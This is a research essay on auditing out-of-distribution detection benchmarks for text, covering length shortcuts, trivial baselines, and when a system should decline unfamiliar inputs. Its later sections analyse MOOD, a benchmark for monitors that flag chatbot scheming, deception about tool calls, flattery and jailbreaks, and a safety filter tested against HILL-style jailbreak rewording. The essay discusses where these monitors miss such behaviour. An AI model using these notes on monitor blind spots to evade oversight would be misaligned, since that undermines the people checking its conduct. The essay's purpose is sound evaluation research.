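$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (p+q-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With p and q both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both scores move towards chance, but the better method still scores higher. When the errors depend on length, methods that also depend on length gain or lose relative to the others, which can change the ranking.

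Length may still be a real sign of error in some settings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors of false answers, even when a language model judged correctness, because false answers tended to be longer. Santilli and colleagues had asked models for a single brief sentence, which gives true and false answers less room to differ in length.

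### What carries over to OOD detection

In membership inference, members and non-members should have the same distribution, so a classifier that never uses the model should have an AUROC of 0.5, and any reliable excess is a fault in the benchmark. ID and OOD texts differ by design, so a high score from such a classifier doesn't necessarily mean that an OOD benchmark is flawed. Word counts separate members from non-members in WikiMIA, a membership inference benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.99. They do the same for held-out classes of DBPedia, but there the cause may well be the change of topic that the benchmark is meant to test.

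The remedy of random assignment doesn't work for OOD detection either, because it removes the difference between the sets that the detector has to find. The experiment by Shi and colleagues is easier to adapt. An OOD version would keep one side of the benchmark fixed, change a surface feature of the other, and measure how much the scores change.

The more useful comparison for OOD detection is how much a detector adds to a trivial baseline. *HalluCXR* (2026) makes this comparison for false statements in automated readings of chest X-rays. A model that used the length of the reading, the system's confidence and two other features predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.858, while length alone reached 0.843. The other three features therefore added only 0.015, which a reader would probably overestimate without the length-only figure.

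The baseline should have no more information than the detector. A labelled probe is trained on OOD examples, so a detector that scores below it may still be working well. A baseline that uses only ID data is a fairer comparison. If a neural detector can't beat a baseline that measures how far a text's length is from the ID average, its score on that pair of datasets is no reason to prefer it to the length baseline.

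However, equal scores don't prove that the detector relies on length. Suppose length and a detector each rank 90 of 100 pairs of ID and OOD texts correctly, giving them the same AUROC. If the detector correctly ranks only one of the ten pairs that length gets wrong, it adds almost nothing. If it correctly ranks nine of them, it has information that length lacks.

The baseline must also leave room for improvement for the comparison to be useful. Meeus and colleagues note that when a word-count baseline is nearly perfect, as on WikiMIA, hardly any attack could do better, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model memorised nothing. The same problem could arise on an OOD pair whose texts differ greatly in length, such as 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10. If length alone scores close to 1 there, even a detector that identifies topics perfectly would barely improve on it.

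## When is separation by surface features a flaw, and when is it legitimate?

Whether a surface feature counts as a shortcut depends on the benchmark's aim. Researchers who rely on cross-dataset pairs and those who criticise them often disagree more about that aim than about the data.

### The case for cross-dataset tests

A classifier's test accuracy applies to text like the test set. If developers measured it on film-review extracts of about 19 tokens, they know little about how the classifier handles a full-length review, a contract or a page of computer code. Length and format are signs that a text lies outside the range they tested, and checking them takes no OOD examples and almost no computing power. If an operator wants to know that the source has changed, it doesn't matter which feature reveals the change.

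Uppaal and colleagues, whose near-perfect scores come from cross-dataset pairs, concede that declining all OOD text is more conservative than selective prediction, but consider it less risky in safety-critical applications, where an expert can look at rare and anomalous inputs. Ren and colleagues expect users' inputs to differ significantly from the training data, and call declining all such inputs the most conservative option. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions researchers who want systems to reject inputs even when only the background has shifted, because such shifts usually reduce performance significantly.

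Users also send systems inputs meant for another task. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes this problem from the perspective of Singapore's Government Technology Agency, using the example of a health-policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. Users may make such requests unknowingly or to get around an organisation's rules. Even when the requests are harmless, answering them can create legal risks for the operator.

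Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious version of the defence in *Trust The Typical*, where they argue that safety filters for chatbots should learn what acceptable prompts look like and flag any significant departure. A filter that learns from known attacks will miss new ones, whereas theirs needs no examples of attacks.

### The case against them

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* criticises the use of arbitrary dataset pairs, such as a sentiment dataset as ID and an inference dataset as OOD. Arora and colleagues leave such pairs out because, they argue, users rarely send a system inputs meant for another task. That is more plausible for a classifier behind a review form than for a chatbot, which accepts whatever people type. Neither they nor Chua and colleagues count how often users send off-task inputs. Chua and colleagues' results can't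 show how often real users do this, because a language model wrote their main test prompts.

The broader objection is that a good system should often ignore a change of source, as Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue for images in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. Every dataset has quirks from the way people collected and selected it, so higher scores on cross-dataset tests may only mean that detectors have become better at spotting those quirks. A system should tolerate camera and compression artefacts and flag only changes in what the image shows. Their example is a kitchen with a bed in it. The bed is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should recognise the bed, and would be biased if the kitchen made it less certain.

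For text, the objection means that a cross-dataset test can penalise a better model. Developers want a sentiment classifier to treat long and short reviews alike. The less its embeddings depend on length, the harder it is to separate SST-2 from IMDB with a distance score, and the worse the model looks as a detector.

### What the classifier gets right on "OOD" text

Arora and colleagues also report how accurately each classifier labels the OOD texts, which helps determine whether a system should decline them. The table's last column shows how many correct answers a system would discard for each error it avoided by declining the whole OOD set.

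| Trained on | OOD set | Accuracy on ID set | Accuracy on OOD set | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8% | 92.0% | 11.5 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8% | 94.4% | 16.9 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 95.5% | 89.2% | 8.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 95.5% | 95.4% | 20.7 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2% | 88.9% | 8.0 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 98.2% | 93.2% | 13.7 |
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1% | 67.5% | 2.1 |
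| SNLI | MNLI | 90.1% | 77.9% | 3.5 |
| RTE | SNLI | 75.1% | 82.0% | 4.6 |
| RTE | MNLI | 75.1% | 77.3% | 3.4 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 84.8% | 80.4% | 4.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | 84.8% | 76.5% | 3.3 |

The word-count probe separates SST-2 from Yelp and SNLI from RTE with an AUROC of 0.998 for each pair. Yet the SST-2 classifier is slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test set, while the SNLI classifier's accuracy drops by 22.6 percentage points on RTE. How easily two datasets can be told apart is therefore a poor guide to whether a system should decline to classify text from the unfamiliar one.

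A simple calculation shows when declining makes sense. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the classifier's accuracy on a set of texts is a, answering them pays on average when

$$a - (1-a)\,c > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c < \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The limit on the right, also given in the last column of the table, is 9.1 for the SNLI classifier on its own test set and 2.1 on RTE. If an error does five times as much harm as a correct answer does good (c = 5), the system should answer SNLI texts and decline RTE texts. The SST-2 classifier should then answer SST-2, IMDB and Yelp texts, since its limits are 15.1, 11.5 and 16.9. Declining all IMDB reviews while answering SST-2 items makes sense only if c lies between 11.5 and 15.1. No such range exists for Yelp, because any c high enough to rule out Yelp reviews would also rule out the classifier's own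 test set.

The lower accuracy on RTE isn't all due to the change of source. A classifier trained on RTE reached only 75.1%, and one trained on MNLI reached 76.5%, so RTE seems to be harder than SNLI for all three classifiers. The cause of the errors doesn't affect the decision to decline, but it matters to anyone who cites the drop as evidence that unfamiliar text causes errors. The RTE classifier is more accurate on SNLI and MNLI than on its own test set, so a perfect OOD detector would make this system keep the texts it handles worst.

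The defenders reasonably reply that these accuracies are known only in hindsight. Arora and colleagues could calculate them because IMDB and RTE come with labels, but an operator who receives unlabelled text from a new source can't tell whether accuracy will hold up, as on Yelp, or collapse, as on RTE. Arora and colleagues accept part of this argument. They suggest that adapting the model may be better than detection when the shift is mainly in the background, but they favour abstaining in fields such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction can do far more harm. An operator can also have people label a sample of the texts the detector flags before deciding whether to decline the rest.

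Some scores partly indicate a classifier's accuracy without labels. Across the twelve pairs, the rank correlation between the classifier's loss of accuracy and the detector's AUROC is 0.83 for MSP and 0.20 for perplexity. MSP separates the two datasets well mainly when the classifier does worse on the OOD set. This fits its near-chance result on SST-2 against Yelp, where the classifier's accuracy is high. The exact correlations are uncertain because the twelve pairs come from only six datasets.

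Ren and colleagues found that knowing the source can still help to predict quality. They had people rate summaries of articles, stories and chats from four datasets, then used Kendall's rank correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 means perfect agreement) to measure how well several scores predicted the ratings. On XSum, the ID dataset, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the OOD score. Across all four datasets, it was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the OOD score and 0.422 for a combination of the two. The OOD score hardly distinguishes good from bad XSum summaries, but it helps identify sources on which the summariser does poorly. Even a crude cue that identified chats by their format might help in this way.

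Failing to detect text from a new source can be harmless. In one study, a translation model did well on legal texts that could not be identified as OOD with any of the scores tested, so a system that withholds poor translations was right to let them through.

### New source, new content or likely error

A detector may be meant to find text from a new source, content outside the classes the system knows, or inputs the system is likely to get wrong. Even for the same pair of datasets, the same surface feature can be judged differently under each of these goals. Take SST-2 as the ID set and IMDB as the OOD set, which a rule that flags long texts separates almost perfectly.

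| What the detector should find | Texts it should flag | AUROC of the length rule | Verdict on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new source | All IMDB reviews | 1.00 | A legitimate signal |
| New content | None, since both sets are positive and negative film reviews | Undefined | A cause of false alarms |
| Likely errors | The 6.2% of SST-2 and 8.0% of IMDB texts that the classifier mislabels | 0.53 | Almost irrelevant |

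The figure of 0.53 assumes equal numbers of texts from both datasets. IMDB then accounts for 56% of the classifier's errors and 50% of its correct answers, so knowing that a review is long hardly helps to find the errors. By the same calculation, a perfect source detector would score 0.49 at finding errors with Yelp as the OOD set. With SNLI as ID and RTE as OOD, it would score 0.67, which is useful but far below the near-perfect score it would get if evaluated on source labels.

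If the OOD set were 20 Newsgroups instead of IMDB, a length rule would appear to work for all three purposes. The posts come from a new source, most have content outside the sentiment classes, and a sentiment label would be wrong or meaningless for most of them. But the rule would flag the posts because of their length, not their content, so it would fail on a long film review or a short post about motorcycles.

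Researchers can't avoid the choice by building a detector that is good at everything. Li and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept only the directions in its features that best separated ImageNet from one set of OOD images. Mahalanobis distance then detected that set better and others worse. Researchers can't tell from ID data alone which directions will matter.

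### The same dispute over images

Vision researchers have gone further in separating the targets. On the usual benchmarks, detectors had to tell dogs in one dataset from dogs in another, a goal that *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls impractical. Its benchmarks label images as in- or out-of-distribution by what they show instead of where they came from, and existing methods did much worse on them. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of OOD setting affected results more than the choice of detector.

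Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set of new classes with as little change in appearance as possible. They started from the larger collection that ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes come from, so the known and new images were collected in the same way. They then removed classes that overlap with the known ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". After checking the remaining classes by hand, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

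On OpenImage-O, an OOD set from another source, three newer detectors beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, none of the eight alternatives to MSP beat it by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the detectors could accept sketches of known objects and reject photographs of new ones. All nine had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they usually rated the sketches as more anomalous. MSP came closest to chance with 0.464, and nearest neighbours scored 0.263.

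The results also show that detecting new classes differs from detecting likely errors. Max-Logit, which uses a classifier's largest raw output before the softmax, did 0.7 points better than MSP at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting errors on the same images. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The difference came from known objects that the classifier had mislabelled, which Max-Logit scored as more familiar. This helps when detecting new classes, because the detector should accept those images, but hurts when it should flag them as errors. The same conflict applies to text, although the numbers don't carry over, because these experiments used image classifiers of a kind now several years old.

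### When the claim and the test have different targets

Ganguly and colleagues present their filter as a detector of harmful content, but they take the safe test prompts from general instruction datasets and the harmful texts from elsewhere. One version of the filter reached an AUROC of 0.990 to 0.994 on three sets of hateful or offensive tweets, but only 0.759 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.580 on XSTest, where the harmful requests resemble ordinary instructions. We would expect this gap if the filter responds partly to the difference between a tweet and an instruction. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because the filter reached 0.958 on AdvBench, whose harmful requests are also instructions.

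Their multilingual results raise the same question. The filter learned from English prompts and detected harmful texts about equally well in more than a dozen languages. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to a signature of harm that doesn't depend on language, but they describe the safe test prompts as coming from their own English collection. A harmless Japanese prompt might therefore look just as anomalous as a harmful one. Blocking both would be acceptable for a service that accepts only English instructions. But if the filter is supposed to recognise harm, blocking the harmless prompt would be a false alarm, and the test would need harmless prompts in other languages to reveal it.

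Classifiers trained on labelled attacks can also rely on a prompt's source instead of its content. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a logistic regression on a language model's internal features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A malicious-prompt classifier relied partly on the features that revealed the dataset. Depending on the threshold, 14% to 56% of its 50 most important features counted as dataset shortcuts. Most of these shortcuts came from datasets with only one class of prompt, where recognising the source is enough to get the label right.

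## How should a benchmark be checked before its scores are believed?

Text OOD detection has no agreed procedure for auditing benchmarks. Researchers have tried most of the checks in the table, but seldom together and often on other kinds of benchmark. The table lists them in a practical order, starting with those that need only the data.

| Step | Result that should change a reader's mind | Status |
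|---|---|---|
| State the target: new source, new content or likely errors | Many "OOD" texts are ones the system should accept | Established for class labels, rare for surface features |
| Plot length and format for each side | Length alone ranks most texts correctly, or a marker appears on one side only | Average lengths are common, plots for each side are rare |
| Strip source markers and rerun the detector | The score drops sharply | Established in topic classification, proposed for OOD tests |
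| Run labelled probes, from length alone up to all words | A probe without content words does nearly as well as the full one | Single probes are established in membership inference and occasional in OOD tests; the series is a proposal |
| Run ID-only baselines | A baseline matches the detector | Proposed |
| Report detector scores beside the baselines | The detector fails on the same texts as the baseline | Proposed for OOD tests |
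| Repeat after length matching | The score falls towards 0.5, or the detectors change order | Rare |
| Report every dataset pair | One or two pairs account for a detector's lead | Established |

### The target and the labels

MOOD, a benchmark from May 2026, is a good worked example because it came with an unusually careful audit. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to test monitors, which read a chatbot's conversations and flag unsafe behaviour. The researchers trained monitors on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set. These include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), deception about function calls (commands the chatbot sends to other software) and extreme flattery.

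For each test set, they described the property that should make it out-of-distribution, and a language model judged whether sampled conversations had that property. The table gives the percentage of conversations that had it in the test set, in the monitors' training data and in a larger set of general instructions. The last column lists what each description says about format.

| Test set | Test | Monitor training | Instructions | Format in the description |
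|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 98.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Encoded text (one of three options) |
| Function calls, missing tools | 99.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Opening system message |
| Function calls, hidden use | 100.0 | 0.7 | 3.6 | System message about tools |
| Insecure code | 99.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Code |
| Scheming | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Visible reasoning before the reply |
| Extreme flattery | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | None |
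| Controlling the user | 92.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 | No opening system message |
| Harmless Swahili | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Reply in Swahili |

This is good evidence that most test conversations have the intended property, but weaker evidence that the training data lack it, especially for controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to errors by the judge, but the examples in their appendix are test conversations that the judge rejected. In one, from the flattery set, the assistant answers a request for a parmesan puffs recipe without any flattery, so the judge seems to be right and the test label wrong. Someone would have to read a sample of the training matches to find out whether controlling behaviour is new to the monitors.

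The judge also can't show that the datasets differ only in the intended property. Seven of the eight descriptions mention format. The description of the missing-tools set requires an opening system message, and 99.2% of the set's conversations passed, so nearly all of them must open with one. The results don't show how many training conversations do too, because a conversation with a system message can still fail the other conditions.

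MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, a control that many OOD benchmarks lack. A monitor that combined a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, while the classifier alone flagged none, so the distance score was responding to an unfamiliar language rather than to harm. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the monitor's reference data reduced the share flagged to 7.6%.

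### What overlapping histograms can hide

Feng and colleagues also plotted the token counts and reading-grade levels of the conversations in each set. They found that the test and training distributions overlapped substantially and concluded that surface features don't make detection trivial.

Overlap is a weak test even for length. Suppose the lengths on each side follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

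$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

With d = 1.5, length alone separates the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.86, even though their length curves share 45% of their area, which looks like a substantial overlap on a plot. Feng and colleagues could have reported this AUROC for each test set instead of relying on how the histograms looked.

Features that are weak on their own can also be strong together. Under the same assumptions, ten independent features with an AUROC of 0.64 each would reach 0.87 combined. A word-count probe combines thousands of features, so two separate histograms can't rule out a high score.

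The reading-grade formula uses only average sentence length and average syllables per word. It doesn't measure which words a text contains, and its scores mean little for code or function calls, which have no ordinary sentences. Feng and colleagues report no word-count probe, so their claim holds at most for length and reading level, not for vocabulary or format.

Such a probe would probably do very well on some of the sets. The answers in the insecure-code set are code, and the sample scheming conversation has a bracketed label marking the assistant's internal reasoning. On the flattery set, the most predictive words might be "incredibly" and "insightful", which are legitimate clues. The result for function calls depends on whether the ID conversations contain any, which the paper leaves unclear. An early figure describes successful calls in the training data, but the dataset description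 mentions only prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with chat assistants.

A high probe score would not show that format had inflated the monitors' results. With the threshold set to flag 1% of safe ID conversations, no monitor caught more than 15% of either function-call set or of the insecure code, so the monitors made little use of markers that a simple text search could find. The scheming set is a better place to look for inflation, because adding two OOD scores to one safety classifier raised the share it caught there from 37.1% to 51.4%. If the bracketed label is common in that set, researchers could delete it and measure how much of the gain remains.

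### Baselines fitted to ID text alone

No standard set of ID-only baselines exists for text, but three simple scores would cover length and vocabulary.

The first is length deviation. If L(x) is the number of words in a text and m is the average of log L over the ID texts, the score is

$$s_{\text{length}}(x) = |\log L(x) - m|$$

The logarithm treats halving and doubling alike. If m corresponds to 20 words, texts of 10 and 40 words get the same score.

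Unigram perplexity measures how unusual a text's words are, ignoring their order. It uses the perplexity formula, but each word's probability depends only on its frequency in the ID texts:

$$p(w) = \frac{c(w)+1}{N+V}$$

Here c(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the ID texts, N is their total number of words, and V is the size of the vocabulary, including one entry for unknown words. Adding 1 keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. Suppose N is 1,000 and V is 200, and "the" occurs 50 times, "film" 20 times and "soup" never. Then "the film" has a perplexity of 37 and "the soup" has a perplexity of 168.

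This baseline is especially useful when compared with the perplexity of a neural language model, which also takes context into account. If the neural model has an AUROC of 0.97 on a dataset pair and the unigram model has 0.96, the pair provides little evidence that using context helps.

Word-count distance compares all of a text's word counts, u, with the average word frequencies of the ID texts, v:

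$$s_{\text{words}}(x) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A short text contains few of the words in the ID vocabulary, so it tends to be far from the average even when it comes from the ID source. This score therefore partly measures length, and auditors should recompute it after matching the datasets by length.

Auditors should choose the baselines and their direction before they look at the OOD results. If they try ten baselines and report the best, or reverse the direction of one that scores 0.2, they have used OOD labels. The same caution applies to the detector's settings. Hofmann and colleagues chose those of AP-OOD, their "unsupervised" detector, by testing it on general web text as a stand-in for OOD data, so it used slightly more information than a true ID-only baseline would.

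When a baseline matches a detector, auditors should also report the detector's AUROC on the comparisons the baseline gets wrong. If that AUROC is near or below 0.5, the detector adds little to the baseline on that dataset pair.

### What recent work reports

Recent benchmarks and detectors rarely include such baselines. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two benchmarks for text anomaly detection, adapt classification datasets by treating one class as the anomaly and keeping only a small sample of it, so their normal and anomalous texts come from the same source. AP-OOD and the safety filter of Ganguly and colleagues are detectors tested mainly on cross-dataset pairs.

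| Work | ID and OOD data | Trivial baseline or length control in the main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NLP-ADBench | One class against the rest in eight datasets of news, reviews, emotions and spam | None among 19 methods; average length for each dataset, with both sides combined |
| TAD-Bench | One class against the rest in six datasets of spam, fake news and offensive posts | None among 64 combinations of embedding and detector |
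| AP-OOD | XSum against other news, Reddit stories and chats; WMT15 translation data against other news and specialist texts | None among eight rival methods |
| Ganguly and colleagues | General instructions against toxic posts, jailbreaks and harmful requests | None among the safety classifiers, moderation services and OOD scores |

NLP-ADBench comes closest to a check on vocabulary. Li and colleagues calculate a "lexical burstiness" for each dataset, based on the 20 words most specific to its anomalies. They suggest that short texts with high burstiness favour DATE, a detector that looks for unusual tokens. Their results only partly support this. DATE came first on spam text messages, which fit the description, but also on spam emails, which are long and have low burstiness. On the emotion dataset, which has the shortest texts and the highest burstiness, DATE scored only 0.629, while the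 best method scored 0.933. Readers also can't subtract burstiness from a detector's AUROC to see what the detector adds, because burstiness isn't a detection score.

Average lengths in NLP-ADBench range from 20 to 1,034 tokens, but these figures don't show whether anomalies are longer than normal texts. Spam text messages are probably longer than ordinary ones, since they were more than twice as long in Saghir's test.

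Cao and colleagues found that MiniLM, a small embedding model, reached an AUROC of 0.9626 on spam emails with its best detector, while OpenAI's largest embedding model reached 0.9639. With only 146 spam emails, each figure has a standard error of about 0.011, so the gap of 0.0013 is negligible. Cao and colleagues infer that spam detection relies mainly on surface patterns such as links, nonsense words and repetition. That is plausible, but a small model can also capture some meaning. Scoring the same emails by unigram perplexity and length deviation would test their explanation directly. TAD-Bench fits its detectors to all the data, including anomalies, so these baselines should use the same mixture.

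The finding doesn't extend to the whole benchmark. The best AUROC was 0.642 on hate speech and 0.559 on offensive tweets, where Cao and colleagues think context matters more. An average over all six datasets would hide this difference between datasets.

The detector comparison in AP-OOD shows the same danger. Using the output side of the translation model, the AP-OOD detector had the best average AUROC across eight OOD sets, 0.774 against 0.744 for nearest neighbours. But it came first on only three of the eight, and on legal texts it scored 0.574 against 0.650 for nearest neighbours. Hofmann and colleagues publish the result for every set and caution that results on specific datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect OOD text.

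Stripping markers would be especially informative for AP-OOD. Most embedding detectors average over all the tokens in a text, whereas AP-OOD learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This raised the AUROC for separating XSum from CNN/DailyMail articles from 0.690 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.975. A method that weights tokens selectively could exploit the stock phrases in some CNN/DailyMail articles, such as "Scroll down for video". Hofmann and colleagues looked at the weights for one generated summary from each OOD set and could not trace the anomaly to a few tokens. This is only mild evidence that AP-OOD doesn't rely on stock phrases, because they occur in the input articles and the weights were for summaries. Deleting the phrases from the articles and repeating the test would settle whether AP-OOD relies on them.

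Ganguly and colleagues include one same-source test, which treats the HH-RLHF responses that human raters preferred as ID and those they rejected as OOD. Every method scored close to 0.5. The researchers explain that the preferred responses also contain profanity and that the two sets are nearly identical in meaning. The test removes the difference in source and most of the difference in content together, so it can't show which one the filter relies on elsewhere.

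Ganguly and colleagues also tested the filter on HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. The filter separated 46 such prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.98. They think that the harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the wording, but the student framing could be unusual enough by itself to explain the score. Harmless questions with the same framing would make a good control.

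Readers should also check which error rate a paper reports. Ganguly and colleagues define theirs as the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. But their figures appear to measure the reverse, the share of harmful prompts that the filter accepts when it accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test of excessive refusals with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, one version has a rate of 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. On HILL, the rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. If the definition is reversed, the rates don't support the paper's claim of far fewer false alarms, because the threshold fixes false alarms at 5% for every method.

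### What the checks cost

Length matching can discard most of a benchmark. If both sides have the same number of texts, and p_b and q_b are the shares of ID and OOD texts in length range b, then matching keeps this share of each side:

$$\sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)$$

This is the overlap between the two length histograms. It would be about 45% for the bell curves above, but close to zero for SST-2 and IMDB. Matching is therefore hardest for the pairs that need it most, because datasets with very different lengths have few texts that can be matched.

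Matching also changes the mix of texts, as it did in Saghir's test, so auditors should report how many texts they kept and give the original score beside the matched one. They could discard fewer texts by calculating the AUROC only from pairs of ID and OOD texts whose lengths are within, say, 10% of each other. This excludes only texts with no counterpart of similar length in the other dataset.

Stripping can remove what a detector should find. A link or phone number may be an irrelevant trace of the source in one benchmark but the main evidence of spam in another, so Cao and colleagues keep the original text in TAD-Bench. Filtering out whole texts because a probe classifies them correctly is even riskier. In a benchmark of unseen topics, it would remove the clearest examples of each topic and leave the ambiguous ones. It can also create new differences. In one membership inference benchmark,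 a strict filter made member and non-member code easier to tell apart.

Stripping the calls from MOOD's function-call sets makes no sense, because the calls are what the assistant lies about. It would be better to add function-call conversations to the ID side in which the assistant reports a failed call honestly. For the insecure-code set, the ID side could include secure answers to the same programming requests. The tests would then measure whether a monitor notices deception or insecure code in a familiar format. Developers who worry about wholly unforeseen situations might prefer to keep the original version as well, because in those situations an unfamiliar format is part of what the monitor should detect.
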